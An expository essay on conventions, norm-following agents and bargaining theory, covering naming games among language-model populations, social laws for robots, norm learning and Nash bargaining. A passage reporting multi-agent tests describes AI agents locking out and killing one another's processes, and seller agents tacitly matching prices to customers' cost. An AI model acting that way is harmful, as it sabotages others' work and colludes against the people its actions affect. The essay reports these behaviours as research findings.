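The game has two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other waits, and each driver prefers the one in which they go. If they have no way to choose between these equilibria, they can randomise. When each goes with probability 1/10, going is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as waiting, so neither has a reason to change. Both then wait 81% of the time and collide 1% of the time, and each driver's expected payoff is 0.

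A traffic light could show green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver getting green half the time. If both obey it, they never collide, and each can expect ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Neither gains by disobeying. A driver with a green light knows that the other has a red one and gets 1 by going, while a driver who ignores a red light gets −9. The game theorist Robert Aumann called this arrangement a correlated equilibrium. The players receive linked signals, and none can do better than follow their own while the others follow theirs. The coin toss that sent both diners to one restaurant was another example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Skyrms and Vanderschraaf hold that conventions in general are correlated equilibria.

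A norm can coordinate people the way a traffic light does. Under the rule "give way to the car on your right," the signal is the drivers' positions, which both can see. The economist Herbert Gintis compared such a norm to a choreographer, who gives all the dancers steps that fit together. Sugden describes a similar rule for property disputes, in which whoever already holds the item stands firm and the other person gives way.

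A norm-following driver at this crossing needs to know its position and the rule, and can ignore the payoffs. A goal-directed driver also obeys the rule, but it does so because of the payoffs, and different payoffs could make it stop obeying. For example, if it drove an armoured truck that loses nothing in a collision, going would always be at least as good for it as waiting.

The rule has limits. If four cars arrive at once, each has another on its right, so everyone waits. If a visitor comes from a place where drivers give way to the left, the two rules together are worse than no rule. Half the time both drivers give way, and half the time both think they have priority and collide. Each driver's expected payoff is then ½ × 0 + ½ × (−9) = −4.5, compared with 0 from randomising.

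### How groups settle on a name

A signal helps only those who already know what it means, so a group must come to share a rule that nobody announced. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which randomly paired members of a group each propose a name for something and succeed if the names match. After each round they move on to new partners, and nobody sees the whole group. In 2015 Centola and Baronchelli found that groups of people playing this game settle on a single name.

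Centola and colleagues (2018) then tested how firmly such a group holds on to its name by adding people who used a rival name whatever their partners did. Once these committed members made up about 25% of a group, the rest adopted the rival name. This threshold varies. Models of the process give thresholds from 10% to 40%, and observations outside the laboratory vary even more, from 0.3% for some changes in language and custom to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point.

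Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with language models. Their standard population was 24 copies of one model. Each agent chose from ten letters as names and remembered its last five interactions. The prompt described a game with one other player and didn't mention a population. Populations of all four models tested reached a shared name, three of them by the fifteenth round. Agents also reached a shared name in populations of 200 and in games with 26 names.

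These agents did have an objective, because the prompt told them to maximise their points, with 100 for a match and minus 50 for a mismatch. The results therefore show that conventions can form among language models, but not that they form among agents with no goal. Still, a simple rule of thumb could have produced the agents' early play. In one set of games with two names, Q and M, agents repeated their name 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure.

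Some names won more often than others, even in models that showed no preference on their first move. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. In one model, Llama 3.1, agents chose M 50.8% of the time on the first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third move the share had risen to 56.3%, because agents responded differently to memories that were mirror images of each other.

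A small bias of this kind can help. Suppose two of these agents play only with each other and begin with a mismatch, one choosing Q and the other M. Both will probably switch, with probabilities 0.951 and 0.995, so there is about a 95% chance that they mismatch again. On the third move, the agent that began with Q chooses M with probability 0.549, and the other chooses M with probability 0.848. They match with probability 0.549 × 0.848 + 0.451 × 0.152, or about 0.53. If the agents treated the two letters alike, each returning to its own first letter with probability *r*, they would match with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), which is never more than 0.5. The bias towards M therefore acts as a very weak focal point, even if neither agent notices it.

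The same bias makes some conventions much easier to overturn than others. When Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, the share needed to change the name ranged from 2% for a weak name in Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for a strong name in Llama 2. Even without committed agents, Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned a weak name. A convention among copies of a language model may therefore look settled but be very easy for a single agent to change.

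### Precedent or shared training

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might be reproducing experiments they had read about. When they showed a model the prompt, it identified a coordination game and predicted rapid agreement. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models mistook it for a two-player game. The model's output gave the best policy for such a game as keeping the first name that works. If every agent had done so, different pairs would have kept different names, and the population would never have agreed. A committed minority also would not have changed the outcome if the agents had been reproducing one they already knew.

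The reply shows convincingly that the agents respond to what happens to them, but it leaves more doubt about where their agreement on a particular name comes from. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let the agents choose from the whole alphabet, the population always settled on A because nearly every agent chose A before it had any experience of the game, which left hardly anything to negotiate.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested how much this matters across twelve open-weight models. The naming game again had 24 agents and ten names, and at first every agent saw the names in the same order. Conventions formed, but largely because the agents favoured the same names from the start. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the list in its own random order, seven of eight models still coordinated but took one and a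 half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer coordinated reliably. In another test, presenting an agent's description of itself as a table instead of a sentence stopped one model from forming conventions at all. Even so, convention formation was the only finding that Bin Tareaf rated as robust in the study, which also covered cooperation and bargaining games.

Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list of names for every agent at every move, so list order can't explain their results. But a preference for certain names learned in training is hard to remove, and it isn't clear that one should want to remove it. Copies of a model coordinate with the help of what they all learned before they met, much as Schelling's respondents relied on their shared knowledge of New York. Success among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that agents built on different models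 would coordinate.

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, came closer to testing agents without an objective, because their prompt offered no points. Each of up to 150 agents kept a list of words. When a speaker proposed a word, the listener saw its own list and answered yes or no to adding the word. If the listener said yes, both agents dropped every other word. If it said no, it still added the proposed word to its list if the word was new. Let π be the probability of a yes to a word already on the list, and φ the probability of a yes to a new one. They derive that a population with two words left will move towards agreement if 3π − 2φ − 1 > 0. For a perfectly consistent listener, with π = 1 and φ = 0, the left side equals 2.

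Most of the populations agreed on one word. The exception was Microsoft's phi3 at the lowest temperature (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). With π at about 0.75 and φ near 0, it scores about 1.25, so it should have had no trouble choosing between two words. But its agents had collected more than thirty words each, and still had them when the run ended after 175,000 interactions. At high temperature the same model agreed quickly. The experiment shows that a population can reach a convention when no agent is pursuing one, though much of the agreement comes from a rule the researchers wrote that makes two agents drop their other words.

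### Agents that must treat each other as peers

Naming games have a fixed set of moves and a clear signal of success. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes looser tests, in which copies of its Claude models shared a task as peers with no clear hierarchy. The copies did well when the work divided easily. Forty-five agents with a common forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, and some of them specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computation, but their instructions limited them to the core of each project. In the core alone, the two groups found about as many flaws per unit of computation.

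Writing a computer game together was harder, because each agent's code depended on the others'. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but they avoided conflict by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got it accepted. Assigning the agents to teams such as programming or art, or making one chief executive, made little difference.

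Agents that reason alike find it easier to make the same choice and harder to make different ones. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop", which would have been a good result in a naming game. When agents had to share a job queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they all flooded it with requests. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. This is the same problem as the crossing, with more agents. If they all reason the same way from the same information, they all act at once, so they need something like a traffic light to assign them different roles.

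Agents can coordinate through a public signal alone when matching each other is profitable. Anthropic set three to eight agents to sell the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. They had no private channel, but they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board, which would be bad for customers.

In the harshest test, three copies of a model each had four hours to translate the same program into a different programming language, without knowing at first that the others existed. They soon took each other for saboteurs and began to lock one another out and kill one another's processes. Some later realised that the others were also following instructions, apologised in written notes and called a truce. Across 120 runs per model, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or not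 at all. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest between the three versions, and the losers gave way. The agents had no precedent for sharing the program, and those that settled the conflict peacefully did so by talking.

### Where precedent runs out

Precedent can keep a group coordinated on a familiar problem when the members have little reason to care which solution they use. They need to remember what others did and tend to do the same, but they don't need to rank outcomes or reason about each other's reasoning. A situation that is new in some respect is harder, because a record of past behaviour can support more than one rule. Suppose a dealer has always sold desks for $90, and every one of them cost $180 new. The next desk cost $300 new. If the rule was "$90 for a desk", the price is $90, and if it was "half the price when new", it is $150. Buyer and seller may remember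 exactly the same sales and still disagree. Sugden argues that this is true of learning in general, and that people can coordinate by precedent only if they already agree about which patterns to carry forward. Copies of one model probably agree on most of these patterns, but a person and a model, or two different models, may not.

People with no shared history can sometimes coordinate on a focal point, but only if it stands out to both of them. A visitor who has never heard of Grand Central would not think to wait there at noon. If several options stand out equally, the parties can only guess, and two agents choosing at random among ten names will match one time in ten. Repeated play usually breaks the tie, but it can take a very long time, as with phi3's overloaded lists. It is quicker to let one party choose, toss a coin that both can see, or have a designer set the rule in advance.

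Precedent can also keep a group at a solution that is bad for everyone. In Rousseau's stag hunt, two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after hares gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If both have always hunted hares, neither gains by switching first, and a hunter who simply follows precedent will not look for a reason to switch. Leibo and colleagues conclude that changing an established convention generally takes collective action, because one person's new behaviour sets only a weak precedent while everyone else keeps to the old one. The committed minorities in the naming games are a small-scale version of such action, and they succeed just as well when the new name is no better than the old one.

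## Norms and roles in artificial agents

When a group has no precedent to follow, its members can wait for a convention to form, or someone can write the rules before they meet. Researchers who study multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs or robots acting in a shared environment, began by writing the rules. Building agents that learn norms nobody gave them, or that act sensibly when two of their norms conflict, proved harder.

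### Social laws

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building full of mobile robots programmed by different people. No programmer could foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated whenever their paths crossed would get little else done. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that the designers agree in advance on social laws, such as keeping to the right, that every robot obeys.

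Formally, a social law is a set of constraints, each specifying an action and the conditions under which it is forbidden. The law must be strict enough to keep agents from wrecking one another's plans but leave them enough freedom to reach their goals. To define this balance, the designer chooses focal states, the situations that an agent may need to move between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent in one has a legal plan that is guaranteed to reach the other, whatever other agents do within the law.

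In one example, each robot on a four-by-four grid can move to a neighbouring square at every tick of a clock. Two robots collide if they are on the same square. Every square is a focal state. With no law, a robot can't be sure of reaching any other square, because another robot may be in the way. A law against all movement prevents collisions but is not useful, because no robot can reach another square.

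Shoham and Tennenholtz's simplest traffic law sends all the robots round one loop through all 16 squares of a four-by-four grid. They go up the right-hand column, left along the top row, and down one square. They then go right along the second row to the third column, down one square, left along the third row, down again, and right along the bottom row to where they began. Every robot moves one square per tick, so robots that start on different squares never occupy the same one, and each reaches any square within 15 moves. The law is therefore useful, but a robot in the top row needs all 15 moves to reach the square immediately to its right. On a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, the worst trip takes *n*² − 1 moves.

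A less restrictive law is enough for robots that can sense others one square away. Each robot still plans its own route, but it must follow a network of one-way streets laid over the grid, give way at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and obey special rules in the blocks between streets. If the grid is large and has few robots, a trip that would take *n* moves on an empty grid takes about 3*n*.

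Finding a useful law automatically is, in general, an NP-complete problem. A computer can check a proposed law in time polynomial in the number of states, and a polynomial-time method for finding one would yield polynomial-time methods for a large class of other problems. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove this by translating 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into the design of a law. The result leaves open whether the search must take exponential time and whether typical cases are hard. Designers also need to solve the problem only once, before the robots start work. They can solve it in polynomial time if an agent's state has only a few components, such as location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each component.

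All of this assumes that the robots obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents come from different designers, some laws might be irrational for them to follow.

### Duties to a role and to a person

Most workplace norms, unlike the traffic laws, do not apply equally to every robot. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) gives the example of Andy, who works in a shop. Andy has an obligation to go to work each weekday, a prohibition on telling other companies confidential information, and permission to take a day off if he has asked in advance. The permission does not require Andy to do anything, but it overrides his obligation to go to work on the days it covers.

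An obligation becomes a role norm when holding the role is one of its conditions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, write an obligation as a condition that triggers it, a required result and a time limit. In their simulated village, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps, but a farmer who sees the same river has no such duty.

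Other duties are owed to someone in particular. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, count commitments as norms, along with legislation and contracts. Munindar Singh, a co-author, has long analysed a commitment as a relation with four parts: a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result. For example, a seller might commit to shipping a buyer a desk if the buyer pays $80. Once the buyer pays, the seller owes the desk unconditionally. Shipping it discharges the commitment, and the buyer can also release the seller. This definition doesn't refer to what either party wants, so an agent without an objective can take on a commitment, and others can check whether it has kept it.

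The desk may never be delivered, however, even if both sides keep their commitments. Suppose the seller is committed to ship once the buyer pays, and the buyer is committed to pay once the seller ships. Both can wait forever without breaking a commitment. To prevent this, one of them has to commit to going first, or a third party has to hold the money.

### An order among beliefs, duties, plans and wants

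Andy also has plans and wishes, which may conflict with his duties. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, divide an agent into components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires (hence the name). Each component is a list of if-then rules. The agent starts from what it observes and applies one rule at a time, rechecking its belief rules after each new conclusion in case another now applies. A rule can't add a conclusion that contradicts an earlier one, so when components conflict, the one applied first prevails.

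Of the 24 ways to rank an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, Broersen and colleagues consider the six that put beliefs first, because an agent that puts desires ahead of beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. If it wanted a long holiday but couldn't get time off, it would conclude that it was going anyway. They call an agent social if it puts obligations before desires, and selfish if it does the reverse. A simple-minded agent puts its existing intentions ahead of both, so it sticks to its plans unless something makes it reconsider.

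In one of their examples, an agent intends to go to a conference and believes that its plane ticket is expensive. It has an obligation not to spend too much on the trip, but it desires a good hotel. A simple-minded social agent applies the obligation before the desire. Because the ticket is expensive, it concludes that it must stay somewhere cheap, which blocks the desire. A simple-minded selfish agent applies the desire first and takes the good hotel. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, likewise define an agent's type by how it resolves such conflicts.

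An agent with two conflicting duties sometimes has to consider what further duties each choice would create. In a case that Broersen and colleagues take from Dignum and colleagues, Al owes Bob one task and Chris another, and can't do both. If Al decides against Bob's task, he must warn Bob. The task may be trivial, but failing to warn Bob would make Al look unreliable, so Al has to work out the consequences of each option before choosing. A fuller version of the architecture therefore builds several complete sets of conclusions and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues leave the method of selection open and list random choice as one option.

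A BOID agent doesn't need numerical values. Its list of desires could also be empty, in which case it would act only on its beliefs, duties and plans, much like the norm-following agent that has no goal even while acting.

### Learning norms by watching

Designers can't list every norm in advance, so agents will have to pick some up from others. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. A newcomer assumes that the others share some set of norms, and tries to work out which. It proceeds as follows:

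1. It begins with a list of 68 possible norms and gives each a low probability.
2. It watches what the other agents do in each situation.
3. For each possible norm, it calculates how likely those actions would be if the others were pursuing their own rewards while obeying that norm.
4. It raises the probability of norms that make the observed actions more likely and lowers the rest, using Bayes' rule.
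5. It obeys any norm whose probability passes a threshold.

Suppose the newcomer assigns a 5% probability to a norm against taking apples from other agents' land. It then sees a villager walk past a neighbour's apples. If a villager would do this 90% of the time under the norm and 30% without it, the observation triples the odds, from 1:19 to 3:19, and the probability rises to about 14%. After six such observations the odds are 729:19 and the probability is about 97%, because the villagers keep passing up something they would otherwise want.

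In the main experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. After 300 steps it had learned 83% of the real norms on average, whereas methods that learn by trial and error need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, or about nine imaginary norms for every four real ones. Some imaginary norms came from coincidences. For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaner never let it get that dirty. Others overlapped with real norms, and the newcomer could not tell them apart because it updated its belief in each norm separately. The newcomer was also unsure of one real norm, that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples. Its confidence in that norm averaged only 0.4, because farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed.

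Role norms were also harder to pass on. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with new ones, a prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The duties of particular roles died out even when agents lived for 600 steps. New agents could learn the general prohibition from everyone, but a new cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, and they often abandoned a duty halfway through.

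Three new agents with nobody to copy converged on shared norms without any punishment. Many of these norms served no purpose. The agents were built to dislike breaking any norm they believed in, so a pointless norm could persist once they all suspected it existed.

Agents built on language models can also pass norms on by talking. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an early architecture of this kind, in which ten agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spent two simulated days around a café. Three were "norm entrepreneurs", who started with their own norms and campaigned for them. A smoker called Carlos put out his cigarette when another customer complained, but he lit up again within minutes and an entrepreneur told him off. He then recorded "no smoking indoors" as one of his own norms, and the next day he reminded someone else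 of it. In all five runs, every agent came to accept and follow the norms against smoking indoors and being noisy in public.

The setup strongly favoured these norms, since all three entrepreneurs supported them and agents were prompted to look for norms in what they heard and to plan accordingly. Tipping is more revealing because the agents began evenly split, with five for it and five against. It became the norm every time, though two of the three entrepreneurs supported it.

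Agents that learn from others may learn bad behaviour. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, therefore gave their agents a principle that doesn't depend on what others do. They used the philosopher John Rawls's maximin rule, which is to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Their RAWL·E agents learn from rewards for things like finding and eating berries. An agent also adds 0.4 to its own reward when its action improves the position of the worst-off agent, and can subtract 0.4 when it doesn't.

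Woodgate and colleagues compared groups of four such agents with groups that lacked the rule, on plots of land that grew different amounts of food. They measured an agent's well-being by how long its health and its store of berries would keep it alive. The well-being of the worst-off agent averaged 10.82 with the rule and 7.18 without it, and total well-being was 59.80 with the rule and 51.50 without it. The RAWL·E agents more often learned to throw berries to a struggling neighbour when they were healthy themselves. The gain for the worst-off is unsurprising, since the agents received the extra reward for producing it. The higher total is better evidence for the rule, because they had cut the RAWL·E agents' rewards for finding and eating berries to keep the comparison fair.

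### When an agent can't obey all its norms

The more norms an agent acquires, the more often two of them will conflict. Ren and colleagues' agents avoid some conflicts by rejecting any new norm that contradicts one they already hold. This keeps the list consistent, but the order in which an agent hears about norms is a poor guide to their importance. Rejecting contradictory norms also doesn't help when two norms conflict only in an unusual situation.

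Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, let an agent temporarily suspend a norm. Each step of suspension adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Penalties are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so later ones count for less. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected total penalty, so it tends to suspend the least important norms for the shortest possible time.

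They tested the method on a simulated cleaning robot with four norms. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and protecting people from injury 40,000. In one scenario there is broken glass on the floor, and a person in the next room is on the phone. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot. The person might walk in and get hurt, but will be safe if the robot gives a warning. These are the robot's options:

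| Choice | Norms at stake | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the glass | Cleaning, protecting people | At least 5,001 |
| Vacuum up the glass | Avoiding damage | 200 |
| Warn the person and leave the glass | Cleaning, not interrupting | 103.96 |

Ignoring the glass for even one step carries a penalty of 1 for the dirty floor, plus an expected penalty of 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,000 for the 12.5% chance of an injury. To give a warning, the robot needs one step to reach the person, who will still be on the phone with probability 0.8, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass there permanently carries a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The robot therefore interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

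That is a sensible choice, but it depends on how much the robot discounts future violations. If the discount factor were 0.999 instead of 0.99, the total penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 1,000, and the robot would vacuum it up and accept the damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. Their method also needs someone to supply the weights, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

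An agent doesn't need weights if it has a rule for ranking its norms. Joyce describes three such rules from law. One favours the norm from the higher authority, another the more recent norm, and the third the more specific norm. The third rule resolves an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which one norm is not to eat with your fingers and another is to eat asparagus with your fingers. We can see that the second norm is an exception to the first without knowing who made either norm or when.

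The three rankings, by authority, recency and specificity, can give different answers. Suppose the owner of a furniture shop banned all discounts last month, and a junior partner said this morning that neighbours get 10% off. A neighbour now wants a desk. The ban ranks higher by authority, but the discount ranks higher by recency and specificity. If the owner had announced the ban this afternoon, the discount would rank higher only by specificity. The dealer needs another rule to choose among the rankings. Sometimes none of them settles the conflict. Andy must answer the phone immediately and also serve customers at the till. If the same manager gave both instructions on the same day, they tie on authority and recency, and neither is clearly an exception to the other.

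Joyce's own method, which appeared online in 2025, works with any of these rankings. It draws each norm as a point and joins two points with a line if the norms conflict. It then colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, which means that norms of the same colour never conflict. Each colour gets a score for how many of its conflicts its norms would win under the chosen ranking, and the agent adopts the norms with the highest-scoring colour. (The printed formulas for recency and specificity are the wrong way round and favour older and more general norms.)

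Joyce proves that the adopted set is always "admissible", a term from argumentation theory. An admissible set contains no conflicts, and for every norm that attacks one of its members, it contains a norm that attacks back. Because Joyce treats every conflict as mutual, each norm attacks whatever attacks it, so admissibility here requires only that the set contain no conflicts.

Colouring can also tie unrelated conflicts together. Andy has to choose between the phone and the till, and between keeping company information confidential and sharing it with a partner company. Suppose the phone matters more than the till, and sharing matters more than confidentiality. If the colouring groups the phone with confidentiality and the till with sharing, Andy gets one of the two choices wrong whichever colour he adopts, even though answering the phone doesn't conflict with sharing the information.

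A more refined version, which Joyce calls curtailment, limits the losing norms instead of discarding them. If one norm says to work from nine to five and another says to take lunch from twelve to one, the agent can work from nine to twelve and from one to five. The order matters, because limiting the lunch norm to the hours outside work would leave no time for lunch. Joyce tested the simpler versions on random conflicts among 16 norms. When the aim was to keep as many norms as possible, they kept roughly as many as a search for the largest conflict-free set. The tests did not examine whether an agent would behave better as a result.

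### Whether weights bring back a utility function

Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot minimises an expected sum of weighted costs, and the negative of that sum is a utility function. The function does more than list the robot's choices, since the same four weights can be used to predict what the robot will do in rooms it has never entered. The robot is best described as a goal-directed agent whose goal is to obey its norms.

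The same is true of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's villagers, who subtract a cost for breaking norms from the reward they get from apples, so in principle they would trespass for enough apples. RAWL·E agents add fairness to their other rewards in much the same way. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that this puts different objectives on a single scale and allows implicit comparisons between them.

An agent can attach numbers to its norms without maximising anything. Ren and colleagues' agents give each norm a "utility" from 1 to 100. These scores help decide when an agent should merge its norms into more general ones, but a language model reads the norms and writes the plans without adding up the scores. The scores may be a poor basis for planning, because human evaluators noticed that most norms scored between 80 and 100, whatever their importance.

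Ranking norms in a strict order avoids a utility function only when the agent faces risk. If every outcome is certain, weights can reproduce the order. With three norms weighted 4, 2 and 1, breaking the first is worse than breaking both of the others, so the agent makes the same choices as one that follows the strict order. Under risk, the choices can differ. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, a chance of injury below 200/40,000, or 0.5%, counts for less than certain damage to the robot. Under a strict order, even a one-in-a-million chance of injury would outweigh the damage. No finite weights give that result for every probability, so an agent with a strict order is not maximising expected utility. But nearly everything a robot does carries some tiny risk to people, so its other norms would hardly ever affect what it did. A designer can tell the robot to ignore risks below some level,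 but choosing that level takes the same sort of judgement as choosing a weight.

Weights also amount to a fixed objective only if they stay the same. If they change with the agent's role, the agent keeps the same utility function only while it stays in one role.

Language models have no explicit table of the weights they give to norms, but a researcher could estimate the weights implicit in a model's choices by giving it the same two norms many times and varying what is at stake. If the estimates stayed the same across roles and wordings of the case, the model would have a fixed objective for practical purposes. If they shifted with the role, it would be closer to a norm-following agent.

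## Bargaining norms and the division of gains

An agent whose priorities shift with its role has no fixed scale for measuring what a deal is worth to it. Standard bargaining theory requires such a scale because it derives the terms of a deal from how strongly each side prefers one outcome to another. Norm-following agents therefore have to base their terms on something else, usually posted prices, recognised claims, past deals or the parties' roles.

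### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two highly rational people who have equal bargaining skill, know each other's tastes and can both gain from a deal. Instead of modelling their offers and counter-offers, Nash set out conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet:

1. No other available outcome is better for both people.
2. If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally.
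3. If some outcomes they did not choose become unavailable, they still choose the same one.
4. Changing the units of either person's utility makes no difference.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. It measures how much each person gains compared with having no agreement, multiplies the two gains, and selects the outcome with the largest product.

The seller's limit for the desk is $60 and the buyer's is $100. If both value each extra dollar as much as the last, the product of their gains at a price of *p* is (*p* − 60)(100 − *p*). This is 300 at $70, peaks at 400 at $80, and falls back to 300 at $90. The solution is $80, and each side gains $20.

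In Nash's own barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack. Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 4 to Jack and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60, the highest of any available trade. Each person's scale is arbitrary, so these numbers don't mean that Bill gains more than Jack. Doubling all of Bill's numbers would double every product, and the same trade would still have the highest one.

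The solution depends on how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another, which economists measure with gambles. A buyer who values money linearly would be just as happy with a sure gain of $20 as with an even chance of gaining $40 or nothing. A more cautious buyer, for example one whose utility is the square root of the gain, would be just as happy with a sure $10 as with that gamble. For the cautious buyer, the product is (*p* − 60) × √(100 − *p*), which is highest at about $86.67. Both buyers rank the prices in the same order, cheapest first, but the cautious one pays almost $7 more.

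A norm-following dealer may have no answer to the question about the gamble, which leaves no gains to multiply. Or the answer may vary with the setting, if respectable dealers don't gamble with a customer's furniture but anyone at an auction takes chances, and then each setting has a different set of gains. Nash's solution is undefined for such a dealer. An observer could still calculate it from the utilities of the desk's owner, but it would be a standard for judging the deal and would not predict what the dealer will do.

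### Why rankings are not enough

An agent with no numerical utilities may still be able to rank prices, and Zhang and Zhang (2008) point out that rankings are easier to find out than utilities. But rankings contain too little information to settle a bargain between two people. In an example from the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, both people want as much cake as possible, so their rankings are identical, and they would be even if one of them were starving. Shapley (1967) argued in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* that bargaining tests how badly people want things as well as what they want. He also proved that for two parties, no rule based on rankings alone can be both efficient and even-handed.

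The desk shows why. If we measure each side's gain in dollars, the possible deals are pairs of numbers that add up to 40. Suppose we replace each of the seller's gains, *s*, with *s*²/40, and each of the buyer's gains, *b*, with 40 − (40 − *b*)²/40. Larger gains still get larger numbers, so both sides' rankings are unchanged. The new pairs also add up to 40, so the bargaining problem is numerically the same as before, and a rule that works from the numbers must select the same pair. If that pair is 20 and 20, it meant a price of $80 under the old numbering but means about $88.28 under the new one. A rule based on rankings should have given the same price both times, since the rankings didn't change.

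The same contradiction arises for every price between $60 and $100. According to *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players* (Safra and Samet, 2001), only four answers remain: no deal is made, the seller gets the whole surplus, the buyer gets the whole surplus, or each gets all of it, which is impossible.

The difficulty disappears with three parties. Suppose three people are dividing $120 and start with nothing. The first step finds the amounts that would leave nothing for the third person if any two received theirs. These are $60 each, which is more than all three can have. The second step finds the amounts that would leave $60 for the third person, which are $30 each. Repeating the step gives $45, then $37.50, and the sequence approaches $40. Each step depends only on which divisions are possible, so renumbering anyone's utilities makes no difference. With two people,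 the same procedure alternates forever between nothing and $120 each. Shapley found the solution for three parties, and Safra and Samet extended it to larger groups.

Two parties with a limited list of options can also use a rule based on rankings. Kıbrıs and Sertel (2007), in *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives*, study a rule in which each side at first accepts only its favourite option, then its best two, and so on until they have an option in common. If the possible prices for the desk are $65, $70, $80, $90 and $95, the sides meet at $80. If the list is $65, $80, $85, $90 and $95, they meet at $85. The rule produces an agreement, but the result depends on the list, which somebody or some custom has to supply.

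Bastianello and LiCalzi (2015), in *Target-based solutions for Nash bargaining*, keep Nash's product but reinterpret it. Their mediator knows how each side ranks the proposals but not which ones each would accept, and recommends the one that both are most likely to accept. Suppose the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from $60 to $100. At $80, each side accepts with probability 1/2, and multiplying these gives a 25% chance of a deal. At $70, the probabilities are 1/4 for the seller and 3/4 for the buyer, so the chance falls to about 19%. This calculation works for parties that have limits but no utilities, but the mediator needs probabilities and has its own goal of getting a deal.

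Shapley's result covers rules that take utilities as their only input. A rule can avoid it by also using information about what the parties are dividing. *A non-welfarist solution for two-person bargaining situations* (Nicolo' and Perea, 2000) proposes a formal rule of this kind, based on the parties' preferences and the physical options available to them. Everyday bargaining norms also take account of what is being divided, such as dollars, hours or acres.

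### Prices and claims

The simplest such norm is splitting the difference. If the seller asks $110 and the buyer offers $70, the price is (110 + 70)/2 = $90. Neither party needs a utility function, and renumbering utilities doesn't change the midpoint. The seller gains $30 and the buyer $10, so this differs from the Nash solution, although many people would call both results fair.

Splitting the difference works only if other norms keep the opening figures reasonable. Had the seller asked $150, the midpoint would have been $110. The buyer would have refused, and a sale worth $40 to the two of them would have failed. (A shrewd buyer can also exploit the habit, like the one who opened at $20.)

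When people already have claims to something, they can divide it equally, in proportion to their claims, or in some other way. Suppose a furniture dealer goes out of business with $120 in cash, owing $120 to a carpenter and $60 to a van driver. Dividing the cash equally would give them $60 each, while dividing it in proportion to their claims would give the carpenter $80 and the driver $40.

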